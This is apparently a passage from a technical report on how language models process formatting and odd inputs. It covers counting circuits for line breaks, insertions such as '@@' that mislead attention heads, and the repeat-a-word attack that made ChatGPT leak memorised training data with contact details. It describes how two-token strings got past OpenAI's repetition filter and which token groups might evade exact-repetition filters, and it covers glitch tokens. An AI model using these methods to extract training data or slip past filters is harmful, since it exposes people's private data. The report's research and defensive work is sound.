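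They then changed the count while leaving the text alone. At the end of the "aluminum" passage, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average activation for another count *c*:

**a**<sub>new</sub> = **a** − **μ**<sub>42</sub> + **μ**<sub>*c*</sub>

The researchers did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, and shifted the count at the second-to-last token to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the subspace altered whether Haiku broke the line. Equivalent experiments on the model's estimate of the room left on the line had the same kind of effect. These interventions meet the standard for a circuit and cover more of the computation than the work on detokenization does. The main gap is in explaining how the model settles on one line width after seeing several lines.

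### "Visual illusions"

Attention heads often have more than one function, so the researchers looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to code, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the characters "@@" instead. The "@@" closes a header, and the code after it on the same line has its own length, so it makes sense to start the count there.

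The string "@@" makes no sense in a passage about chemistry. Inserting it into the "aluminum" passage without changing the line length split the heads' attention between the newline and the inserted characters and disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

To find out whether any odd insertion would do the same, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions, half of which were one character repeated. Haiku had given the newline a probability of 0.79 in the original passage. Most pairs changed this only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs had a much larger effect, including "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|" and a double backtick. Most of these occur in code or separate one piece of text from another. The pairs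 that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the prediction more.

That correlation supports the explanation but does not prove it. A stronger test would leave the inserted characters in place, restore the heads' original attention, and check whether the line break returned.

The illusion also works when the task is explicitly to compare lengths. The researchers asked Haiku to choose the shorter of two pieces of text, and inserting "@@" into one of them affected its answers regardless of the order of the options. If the part after "@@" was longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option, which fits the idea that it measures from "@@" onwards.

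Neither this study nor its later reproduction on open models turned the effect into a security exploit. The harm is a misplaced line break or a wrong answer about length, and no result connects the counting heads to refusal or to the detection of harmful text. The illusion does show that a few ordinary characters can redirect identified attention heads, and someone who controls only the text of a web page could insert such characters. To matter as much for security, a demonstration would need to involve heads that a safety behaviour depends on.

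### Do open models count in the same way?

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged. Even a model that counted characters perfectly would miss some breaks, because it can't always predict whether the next word will fit.

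Model size did not explain the results. The largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, was right 19.7 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more, although they did not vary the data to test this.

They also trained linear probes to read the character count from each layer. The table gives the best layer for each model and the share of variance in the count that the probe explained there (R²). For two models, the accuracy is the range across the whole family:

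| Model | Best layer | R² | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 62.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 63.9–75.1% (family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 12.3–19.7% (family) |

The average activations again form a curve in most of these models, and some features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are active only within a certain range of positions, as in Haiku. But a linear probe on Haiku already reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, whereas the open models' best layers came later and their probes were less accurate. The curve is also simpler in the open models, where three dimensions capture 94 to 98 percent of the variance in all but GPT-2. In Haiku, six dimensions capture 95 percent.

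The probe results do not reliably predict behaviour. Pythia 160M has a higher R² than Gemma 3 4B, yet it predicts far fewer line breaks. A linear probe detects a quantity that rises steadily along one direction, so it may miss much of the information in a strongly curved representation. Sinii and Balagansky describe their evidence as correlational. They did not delete or replace the count or try the illusions. The same kind of representation is common in open models, but whether they use it as Haiku does is untested.

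### Information stored at newlines and full stops

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a representation can be present and have no effect. Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. In the largest models of three families, probes could decode the coming rhyme from the newline between the two lines. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the newline with one from a couplet with a different rhyme.

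In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect at any layer. Those two models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though the newline held the same information. In Gemma, five attention heads that copy information from that word to the newline account for most of the effect. Replacing only the information these heads copied produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time.

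The role of full stops and question marks also varies between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the activations at all full stops and question marks to zero and checked whether the model could still answer. They also tested keeping only those activations and setting all the others to zero.

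In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient: the model failed without it and did well with it alone. This was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in a Gemma model. In GPT-2's later layers, most of the effect came from the question mark. The question mark is also the last token in puzzles like this one, and a model normally gathers the information for its answer at the last token, so some of the effect may come from its position rather than from its being punctuation.

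The full stops give better evidence because they come earlier in the text. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from another puzzle, then asked a question about the other puzzle's first sentence. In the DeepSeek model, about 20 percent of answers matched the other puzzle at most layers, but about 60 percent did at layer 4. Replacing the whole first sentence became much less effective at the same layer. By then, the model seems to have moved information from the sentence to its full stop. GPT-2 showed a similar but more gradual pattern, while the replacement barely affected the Gemma model.

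Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that deleting articles, commas and other minor tokens from the text also lowered scores on a broad knowledge test and on questions about long documents. Scores fell even when they removed only tokens irrelevant to the question. But deletion also makes the text unusual, so a lower score does not prove that the missing tokens would have stored something important. Replacing activations avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged.

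### Features for formatting

Features that respond to markup can influence how a model judges content. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models. Many reward models favour answers with bold text, headings and lists, even when the content is worse.

The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. Most of the top 100 were in layers 1 to 3. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text, in contexts as different as staff introductions and house advertisements. The search covered only layers 0 to 9 because the dictionary reproduced the reward models' activations poorly beyond that point. Later layers may contain other formatting features.

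Sun and colleagues then set ten of these features to zero in each of six reward models. When the wrong answer was better formatted than the right one, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. When the right answer was better formatted, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, since the models could no longer rely on that cue. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy changed by about one point. The features therefore affect the scores mainly through formatting. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations instead, which requires no dictionary, brought overall accuracy close to chance for most of the models.

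### How much of a model is this?

Line breaking accounts for very few of Haiku's features. The ten character-count features make up one millionth of the dictionary, and the dozens of others Gurnee and colleagues saw related to newlines and wrapped text would bring the total to only a few per million. But the count subspace is active almost all the time, unlike most features, which are active only occasionally. Line breaking is also a prominent skill in small models. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that grouped the predictions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model by the skill involved, and newlines in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 groups.

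Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted the features of GPT-2 XL into types. Features that respond to the form of text rather than its meaning made up 55 percent of the dictionary at layer 0, 25 percent at layer 12, 11 percent at layer 24 and 5 percent at layer 44. This decline fits the early position of the formatting features in reward models. However, the category also includes word endings such as "-tion" and "-ment", so the share devoted to punctuation and markup is unknown. GPT-4 assigned the types, and human annotators disagreed with it in 14 percent of the cases they checked.

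Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, took a random sample of 1,000 features from a middle layer of Qwen3.5 9B. An AI judge looked at ten passages that strongly activated each feature and found that only 17.2 percent of the features represented a concept that a simple rule about wording or punctuation could not explain. The other 82.8 percent include features that such a rule could explain and features with no recognisable pattern.

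The result also depends heavily on the dictionary. When Wang and colleagues trained a new one for the same model and layer, using activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of single-token activations, the share of concepts doubled to 34.8 percent. Such percentages therefore partly reflect how researchers chose to divide up the activations, and don't measure how much of a model's capacity goes to one kind of information.

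None of these surveys counts whitespace, punctuation and markup separately. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) comes closest. It grouped GPT-2 features by the tokens that occur around their strongest activations, and one group consisted largely of punctuation patterns. But the study was a proof of concept on artificial text and did not estimate how common such features are. Even a reliable count would be a poor measure of their importance, since switching off just ten formatting features changed which answers a reward model preferred.

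## Why does repeating one token derail a model?

In July 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, wrote it several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. Other researchers later traced a similar failure in open models to a small circuit and prevented it by changing one neuron. This is the most complete explanation of any exploit in this report, although how the failure leads to leaked text is still a conjecture.

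### The original attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues called the breakdown "divergence" in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). To find memorised text, they compared the output of gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model at the time, with nine terabytes of text from the web and counted exact matches of at least 50 tokens. When they used random snippets of text as prompts, 0.02 percent of the output matched. The repetition attack raised the rate about 150-fold, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different memorised passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

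Only single-token words derailed the model. In a related model whose probabilities are available, the chance of repeating such a word again fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand repetitions. Nasr and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

The researchers told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. ChatGPT also began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms, as 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* (2023).

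Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, a report on security research at Dropbox, describe prompts that got past the filter by repeating a two-token string thousands of times. These prompts drew memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking such prompts too.

Such filters don't change the model itself. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that all 12 open models tested still diverged but almost never produced memorised text. Llama 65B did so in less than 0.14 percent of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35 percent of the tokens in the divergent text came from its training data. Divergence is much more common than leakage, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

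### Why models need attention sinks

The explanation of divergence starts with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The usual sink is the first token of the input. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in inputs of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in all but the two lowest layers.

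Sinks arise largely from the softmax function, which turns a head's scores into attention weights. If *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the score for token *j*, its weight is

exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*m*</sub>)

where the sum covers every token the head can see. The weights always add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later position can see it, and the head can learn to take almost no information from it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this explanation by training models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, where the weights need not add up to one. Those models formed no sinks.

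A head that can switch itself off in this way is useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks stop information from different positions from mixing too thoroughly as it passes through many layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that sinks also help heads concentrate on nearby text. They trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and measured the share of heads that used the first token as a sink. It was 46 percent in the standard model, but 13 percent or less in models trained only on predictions far into a text.

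Sink tokens usually have massive activations, a few values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in Llama 2 7B at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, an MLP in an early layer adds these values to the residual stream, where they remain until a layer near the end cancels them. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The few huge values outweigh everything else, so all sink tokens look nearly identical. Heads can learn to direct spare attention to that one pattern. Full stops and newlines acquire the pattern because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers, as the first token has to.

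### How the model finds the first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) traces the process in Llama 2 7B and finds two stages. In the first, the attention heads in layer 0 mark the first token. Llama's positional encoding gives these heads only the distances between tokens, so they can't identify the first token by its position. Instead, they favor tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself, which gives it a distinctive vector. A single neuron in layer 0's MLP separates first tokens from all others perfectly.

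In the second stage, one or two neurons in layer 1's MLP respond to the mark and add the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently identified the same MLP as the source in Llama 2 7B. Busigin and Pinter found that this MLP also joins word fragments.

The first stage detects when a token has nothing different from itself to attend to. This is normally true only at the start of a text, but the same condition can trigger the first stage later on. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The share of heads in Llama 2 7B that treated this token as a sink rose from under 1 percent to 84 percent. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, although in Mistral 7B the share rose only from 4 to 15 percent.

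They then left attention unmodified and gave the models sequences of one repeated token. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When the researchers inserted a different token near the start, the activations subsided after it. The effect was consistent in three of the five models, but in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B it was weaker and depended on the tokens used.

### Why a long run resembles a single token

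In the attack on ChatGPT, the user's instruction and other tokens come before the repeated word. A single different token near the start protected Llama 3.2 3B in a sequence of 64 tokens, so a short run of repetitions should be harmless. Yona and colleagues proved that this protection fades as the number of repetitions grows, because the vector at the last repetition approaches the vector that the same token would have if it were the entire input.

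A small calculation shows why. Suppose five tokens come before the run, and a head scores each of them 3 points higher than each copy of the repeated word. Since exp(3) is about 20, each earlier token gets 20 times as much attention as one copy. With *n* copies, the share of attention left for the five earlier tokens is

(5 × 20) / (5 × 20 + *n*) = 100 / (100 + *n*)

This share of attention is 99 percent with one copy, 50 percent with 100 copies, 9 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. The rest goes to the copies. In the first layer, every copy supplies the same vector, so their average is also that vector. A lone token, which attends only to itself, gets the same result.

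For a one-layer model, the proof limits the difference between the two cases to

2*rk* exp(δ) / *n*

where *k* is the number of earlier tokens, *r* is the length of the longest vector the head can average, and δ limits how far the scores can differ. Only *n* changes as the run gets longer, so the difference shrinks towards zero. Later layers preserve this, because a small enough change in their input causes only a small change in their output.

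The proof assumes that positional encoding affects the attention scores but not the vectors being averaged. This is true of Llama's rotary encoding but not of GPT-2's learned position vectors. The theorem doesn't give the number of repetitions a real model needs. In Llama 2, 500 copies of a token after a short prefix brought the first attention layer's output close to its output for a single token.

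When a token repeats enough times in a row, layer 0 marks the repeated tokens as first tokens and layer 1 gives them massive activations. Later heads then attend to them as if they were attention sinks, which disrupts the model's normal processing.

This also suggests why multi-token words did not work for Nasr and colleagues. If two tokens alternate, the head averages two different vectors, and the result need not resemble either token alone. But the theorem does not explain why the two-token strings in the Dropbox attack did work. Outside researchers can't check whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contain the same circuit, because OpenAI has not released the models' weights.

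### Testing and patching the circuit

Yona and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to the huge vector at the start token, a control token that marks the beginning of the input, and set them to zero. This shrank the vectors both at the start token and at long runs of repeated words. Because the researchers had chosen the neurons by their effect on the start token, the shrinkage at repeated words is good evidence that both cases use the same circuit.

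They found such neurons in four models. The table also shows how their later patch changed scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Repetitions needed | Layer | Neurons | Change after the patch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 | −1.83 to +0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 | not reported |
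| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | −1.11 to −0.48 |

The number of repetitions is only a guide, since some words never create sinks. In Llama 2, these include "Another", "bit" and "dust".

The circuit also led to a new prediction. In Llama 2, different heads in layer 0 mark different groups of tokens, and for many tokens the output of one head is enough. Such a head should be unable to distinguish tokens within its group, so a sequence of different tokens from one group should trigger the same failure as exact repetition.

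Yona and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of tokens from the same group. After layer 1's MLP, the vectors in one pair had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5, and those in another had lengths of 19.0 and 14.3, all far above those of ordinary tokens. The first token in each pair would have a long vector anyway because of its position, but the second token's length shows that a different token set off the same neurons. A filter that looks for exact repetition would miss such a sequence. However, they did not measure how often these sequences make a model diverge or leak text, so they confirmed the prediction for sinks but not for a working attack. The grouping also seems specific to Llama 2.

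The patch for Llama 2 changes one neuron, number 7890 in layer 1. It copies the neuron's value at the second token to every later position, both in the prompt and in the text the model generates. The second token is normally not a sink, so the neuron can no longer create one later in the text. The patch leaves the real sink at the first token intact.

Unpatched Llama 1 drifted from repeating "poem" into an essay about the nineteenth-century United States. With an equivalent patch, it kept repeating the requested word. Patching had little effect on other tasks, although Mistral's score fell on all five tests. However, the published comparison of outputs covers only two prompts. Measuring how often the model diverges before and after the patch would give much stronger evidence that the circuit causes the failure.

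### From divergence to leaked text

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how sinks lead a model to reveal training data. Their own example of a leak is weak because the model only paraphrased its source. After 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia 12B wrote a description of 3D printing similar to a web page in its training data. Nasr and colleagues had required 50 consecutive tokens to match the training data exactly.

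Nasr and colleagues had proposed that repetition has an effect similar to that of the control token that separates documents in training. A model learns to ignore everything before this token and start a new text, which might be one it has memorised. In support, they found that the attention queries in the last layer of Llama 7B became more similar to the start token's as a word was repeated. This fits the later discovery that repeated tokens activate the same neurons as the start token. But Llama 7B diverged without revealing training data, so the resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

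Attention sinks don't explain every failure with repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied five small Llama and Qwen models that miscounted identical words in a list. The models spread their attention over the list almost as evenly when they failed as in a comparison task where they succeeded, which rules out sinks as the cause.

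### Do newer architectures remove the weakness?

Some recent models have other ways to switch off a head. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant sink in any layer of a model with such gates. The gates reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and they reduced the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

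Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same in their own models. With one gate per head, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 6.4 percent, and the model predicted text just as well. With fixed gates that could not respond to the input, the share was still 41 percent. This difference supports the idea that ordinary models use sinks as a makeshift gate. An extra normalisation step reduced the massive activations, with the largest falling from 3,818 to 520, but 45 percent of heads still had a sink.

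OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instead use a learned sink, a term exp(*b*) added to the softmax denominator, where *b* is a learned number. The term absorbs attention without belonging to any token. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that it receives 34 to 48 percent of the attention in gpt-oss-20b. In a small test model, the same change reduced the first token's share of attention to 0.5 percent.

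Both designs should weaken the circuit that Yona and colleagues found, because they reduce the model's need to give the first token a special vector that repeated tokens could imitate. But neither stops a long run of repeated tokens from drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt. A gate scales a head's output but doesn't change how the head divides its attention. A learned sink adds a fixed term to the softmax denominator, so its share of attention shrinks along with that of the earlier tokens as the run gets longer. Even without the sink circuit, a model with either design could still attend too little to its instructions to follow them. The measurements of sinks in these models don't show whether this happens, because they don't test long repetition.

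## What goes wrong with tokens a model has hardly seen?

A long run of one word disrupts a model because the copies activate a circuit that normally recognises the first token. Other tokens, called glitch tokens, cause errors even when they appear only once in a prompt. In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front) and answered "distribute" instead. Glitch tokens usually arise because developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so the vocabulary can include a token that hardly ever appears in the training text.

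### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens by accident while clustering the embeddings of GPT models. When they checked which token lay nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept appearing, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these strings lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every entry in its vocabulary. It repeated most of them, but answered some with evasions, unrelated words or insults such as "You're a jerk." After a second round of tests with ChatGPT, 374 problem entries remained. The researchers described about 133 of them as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". Many in the second group are fragments of familiar words. ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website" and "ysics" into "physics", so it evidently recognised the fragments but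 completed them instead of repeating them.

Commenters on the post *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the names to the Reddit forum r/counting, whose members count upwards together, one number per post. One of the most active was davidjl123, with 163,477 posts. According to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023), GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The commenters suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer included these threads, so the usernames appeared often enough to get their own tokens. They also suggested that the developers then removed the threads from the model's training text because the threads contained little except numbers. OpenAI has not published either body of text, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

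### Why an entry can go unseen

Byte-pair encoding can produce unused entries even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. In the toy corpus of "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs", suppose the tokenizer continues merging until "pug", "pun" and "bun" each have an entry. The fragments "ug" and "un" keep their numbers, 7 and 8, but no longer appear in the encoded corpus because they are always merged into longer entries. A model trained on this corpus therefore never receives 7 until a user types "bug", which the tokenizer encodes as 0 ("b") and 7 ("ug").

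GPT-2's vocabulary contains similar leftovers. The entries "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint" have consecutive numbers, 30897 to 30899, because the tokenizer built each one from the one before. All three are on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of problem tokens.

What happens to an unseen entry follows from the way training works. Besides its embedding, each entry has an output vector, which the model uses to calculate the token's probability. The embedding receives a learning signal only when the token occurs in the input. The output vector receives one at every position. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the output vector **u** of token *v* by

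Δ**u**<sub>*v*</sub> = −η(*p*<sub>*v*</sub> − *y*<sub>*v*</sub>)**h**

where **h** is the model's final vector at that position, *p*<sub>*v*</sub> is the probability it gave to *v*, and η is the step size. The value *y*<sub>*v*</sub> is 1 if *v* was the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

For a token that never occurs, *y*<sub>*v*</sub> is always 0, so every step pushes its output vector slightly away from **h**. Training pushes the output vectors of all unseen tokens in much the same directions, so they become alike. Their embeddings stay near their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training method steadily reduces all parameters. When such a token appears in a prompt, the later layers receive a vector they haven't been trained to use.

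Rumbelow and Watkins's data fit this account well. They listed the 50 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the average in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. The only single-byte tokens on the list are the 13 whose byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, so the model can have learned almost nothing about them. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is fifth on the same list.

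The problem tokens lie close together in both GPT-2 and GPT-J, even though GPT-J, as one commenter pointed out, has separate tables for embeddings and output vectors. This counts against another commenter's suspicion that the clustering was an artefact of GPT-2, which uses a single table for both, so that the constant pushes on the output side also move the embeddings.

### Finding glitch tokens

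If unseen tokens have similar vectors, researchers can look for them without testing the whole vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) compare each token's vectors with those of known unused tokens, or measure the length of its embedding. They then ask the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens. In Llama 3 8B, they tested 2,540 of the 128,256 tokens and confirmed 556, or 0.4 percent of the vocabulary. Across the models they studied, the share was between 0.1 and 1 percent.

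Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analyses only the table of output vectors. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the method picked out a Chinese string beginning with the words for "plant encyclopaedia", which users had already reported as a glitch token. This one known case shows that the method can work, but it does not show how many others the method misses.

Other methods combine a search with tests of the model's behaviour. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They found 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models with three vocabularies, and the most common symptoms were misspellings and random characters. These tokens tended to cluster in the embedding space, so the researchers' tool, GlitchHunter, tests entries in suspicious clusters first. It took about 80 percent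 less time than testing every entry, but found only 63 percent of the glitch tokens on average. A later tool, GlitchMiner, from Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), guides the search with the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output.

### Tokens that contain part of a character

Tokenizers that start from bytes also create tokens that are not readable text. In UTF-8, the euro sign is the three bytes 226, 130 and 172. If the tokenizer merges the first two, the resulting token is an incomplete character that could also be the start of the rupee sign or the small "2" in H₂O. The model can identify the character only when it receives the next token.

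An incomplete token can be common. If it begins many common characters, it may appear constantly in training data, but always before the same few continuations. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired incomplete tokens that seldom occur together and found that models often failed on the resulting pairs. The models may have learned each token but not the combination.

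Land and Bartolo exclude incomplete tokens from their search. Such a token does not decode to a valid string on its own, so a prompt can't quote it for the model to repeat. Tang and colleagues include these tokens in *GlitchPatch* and ask the model to list and count their bytes instead of their characters.

### How many are there?

Tang and colleagues tested every entry in the vocabularies of ten open models, using the same three tasks as Li and colleagues. They count an entry as a glitch token if the model fails at least one task. By this definition, 17.17 percent of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86 percent of that of Qwen3.8 27B are glitch tokens. The table shows how the figures change with the definition:

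| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the larger one fails on about 6,000 fewer entries. Many of the smaller model's failures must therefore reflect its limited ability rather than a defect in the vocabulary. Limited ability is especially likely to explain failures at counting characters, which language models often get wrong. For a quarter of its glitch tokens, Llama 3.1 8B fails only that test. Tang and colleagues reply that models count correctly for at least 80 percent of their entries, so the failures depend on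 the token and not just on a general weakness. Both explanations can be true, since a model that counts poorly will do worst on long or unusual tokens.

The repetition test alone flags 21 times as many tokens in Llama 3.1 8B as Land and Bartolo found in its predecessor, which has the same vocabulary size. Land and Bartolo tested only the 2 percent of entries whose vectors looked most untrained. Tang and colleagues tested every entry and required an exact copy, so a fragment like "bsite" counts as a glitch token if the model completes the word. The lower figure is a better estimate of how many entries a model hardly saw in training, because the higher one includes every entry that may cause an error, whatever the reason.

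These errors also occur outside the tests. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in three tasks: answering questions about named things, copying sentences, and working with computer code that had the tokens as names. The models failed at least one task for 70.7 percent of the tokens.

### "Fortawesome" and "rastructure"

The name "fortawesome", which programmers encounter when they install a popular icon library, is a single token in one of the models that Tang and colleagues examined. When they asked about "fort awesome", with a space, the model correctly described an icon library. Without the space, it described a game about building forts. The model had the right information but could not retrieve it from the single token.

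This suggests a simple repair, which is to make the tokenizer split the string into parts the model knows. Deleting the merge rule that creates the glitch token would do this, but other words may need that rule. In Qwen3.8 27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token and also an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", which the model handles well as a single token. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails at least one of the tests on it.

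Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge rule of every glitch token in Llama 3.1 8B, which broke more tokens than it repaired. The deletions repaired 36.82 percent of the 22,026 glitch tokens, or about 8,100, but 9.73 percent of the 106,230 normal tokens, or about 10,300, stopped working. Glitch tokens rose from 17.17 to 18.91 percent of the vocabulary.

With GlitchPatch, the tokenizer encodes the text as usual, using unchanged merge rules. A second program then replaces each known glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" remains a single token because the tokenizer can still build it.

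The main difficulty is choosing the replacement. For each glitch token, the researchers first rank possible splits by how often the model fails on the individual parts and on neighbouring pairs. They then try up to eight splits on twelve test questions and score each by

*U* = *F*/12 − 2*R*/*P* − 0.02*A*/8

where *F* is the number of failed questions that the split corrects, *P* is the number the model originally got right, *R* is the number of those it now gets wrong, and *A* is the number of added tokens. Suppose the model originally answered 4 of the 12 questions correctly. A split into three tokens that corrects 6 answers and spoils none scores 0.5 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it also spoils one, the score falls to −0.005. GlitchPatch rejects any split that scores 0.05 or less, and the winner must also pass further questions that played no part in the choice.

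On average, this repaired 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens in the ten models and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. No normal token got worse when tested on its own, because the program never replaces one. But the program does change longer texts that contain a glitch token, which can occasionally lead to a worse answer. In standard benchmarks, it changed the input for 489 questions, correcting five wrong answers and making two right answers wrong.

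The choice of split matters as much for glitch tokens as for artificially split words such as "sh" + "own" and "show" + "n". In Llama 3.1 8B, GlitchPatch repaired 85.0 percent of glitch tokens. Always undoing only the last merge repaired 38.4 percent, and splitting into single characters or bytes repaired 47.6 percent, even with no limit on length.

The repair is far from complete in practical use. It raised average accuracy on the tasks with names, sentences and code from 45.2 to 67.8 percent, so the models still got nearly a third of the answers wrong. About 5 percent of Qwen3.8 27B's glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and other short units, have no alternative split. Developers also have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model. Rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

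### Dedicated structure or missing information?

Unusual inputs can disrupt the useful work done by the circuits for detokenization, line breaks and attention sinks. Glitch tokens could similarly activate particular heads or neurons that produce the strange output. Alternatively, the model may lack the information it needs to interpret the token.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, examined the internals of Llama 2 7B Chat while it tried to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens. It failed on 6,425. They compared these glitch tokens with an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens. The distribution of attention weights was smooth for normal tokens and irregular for glitch tokens. The MLP activations of normal tokens formed a compact cluster, while those of glitch tokens scattered widely. The differences were greatest in layers 19 to 31, the last part of the network. Two other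 models showed similar patterns.

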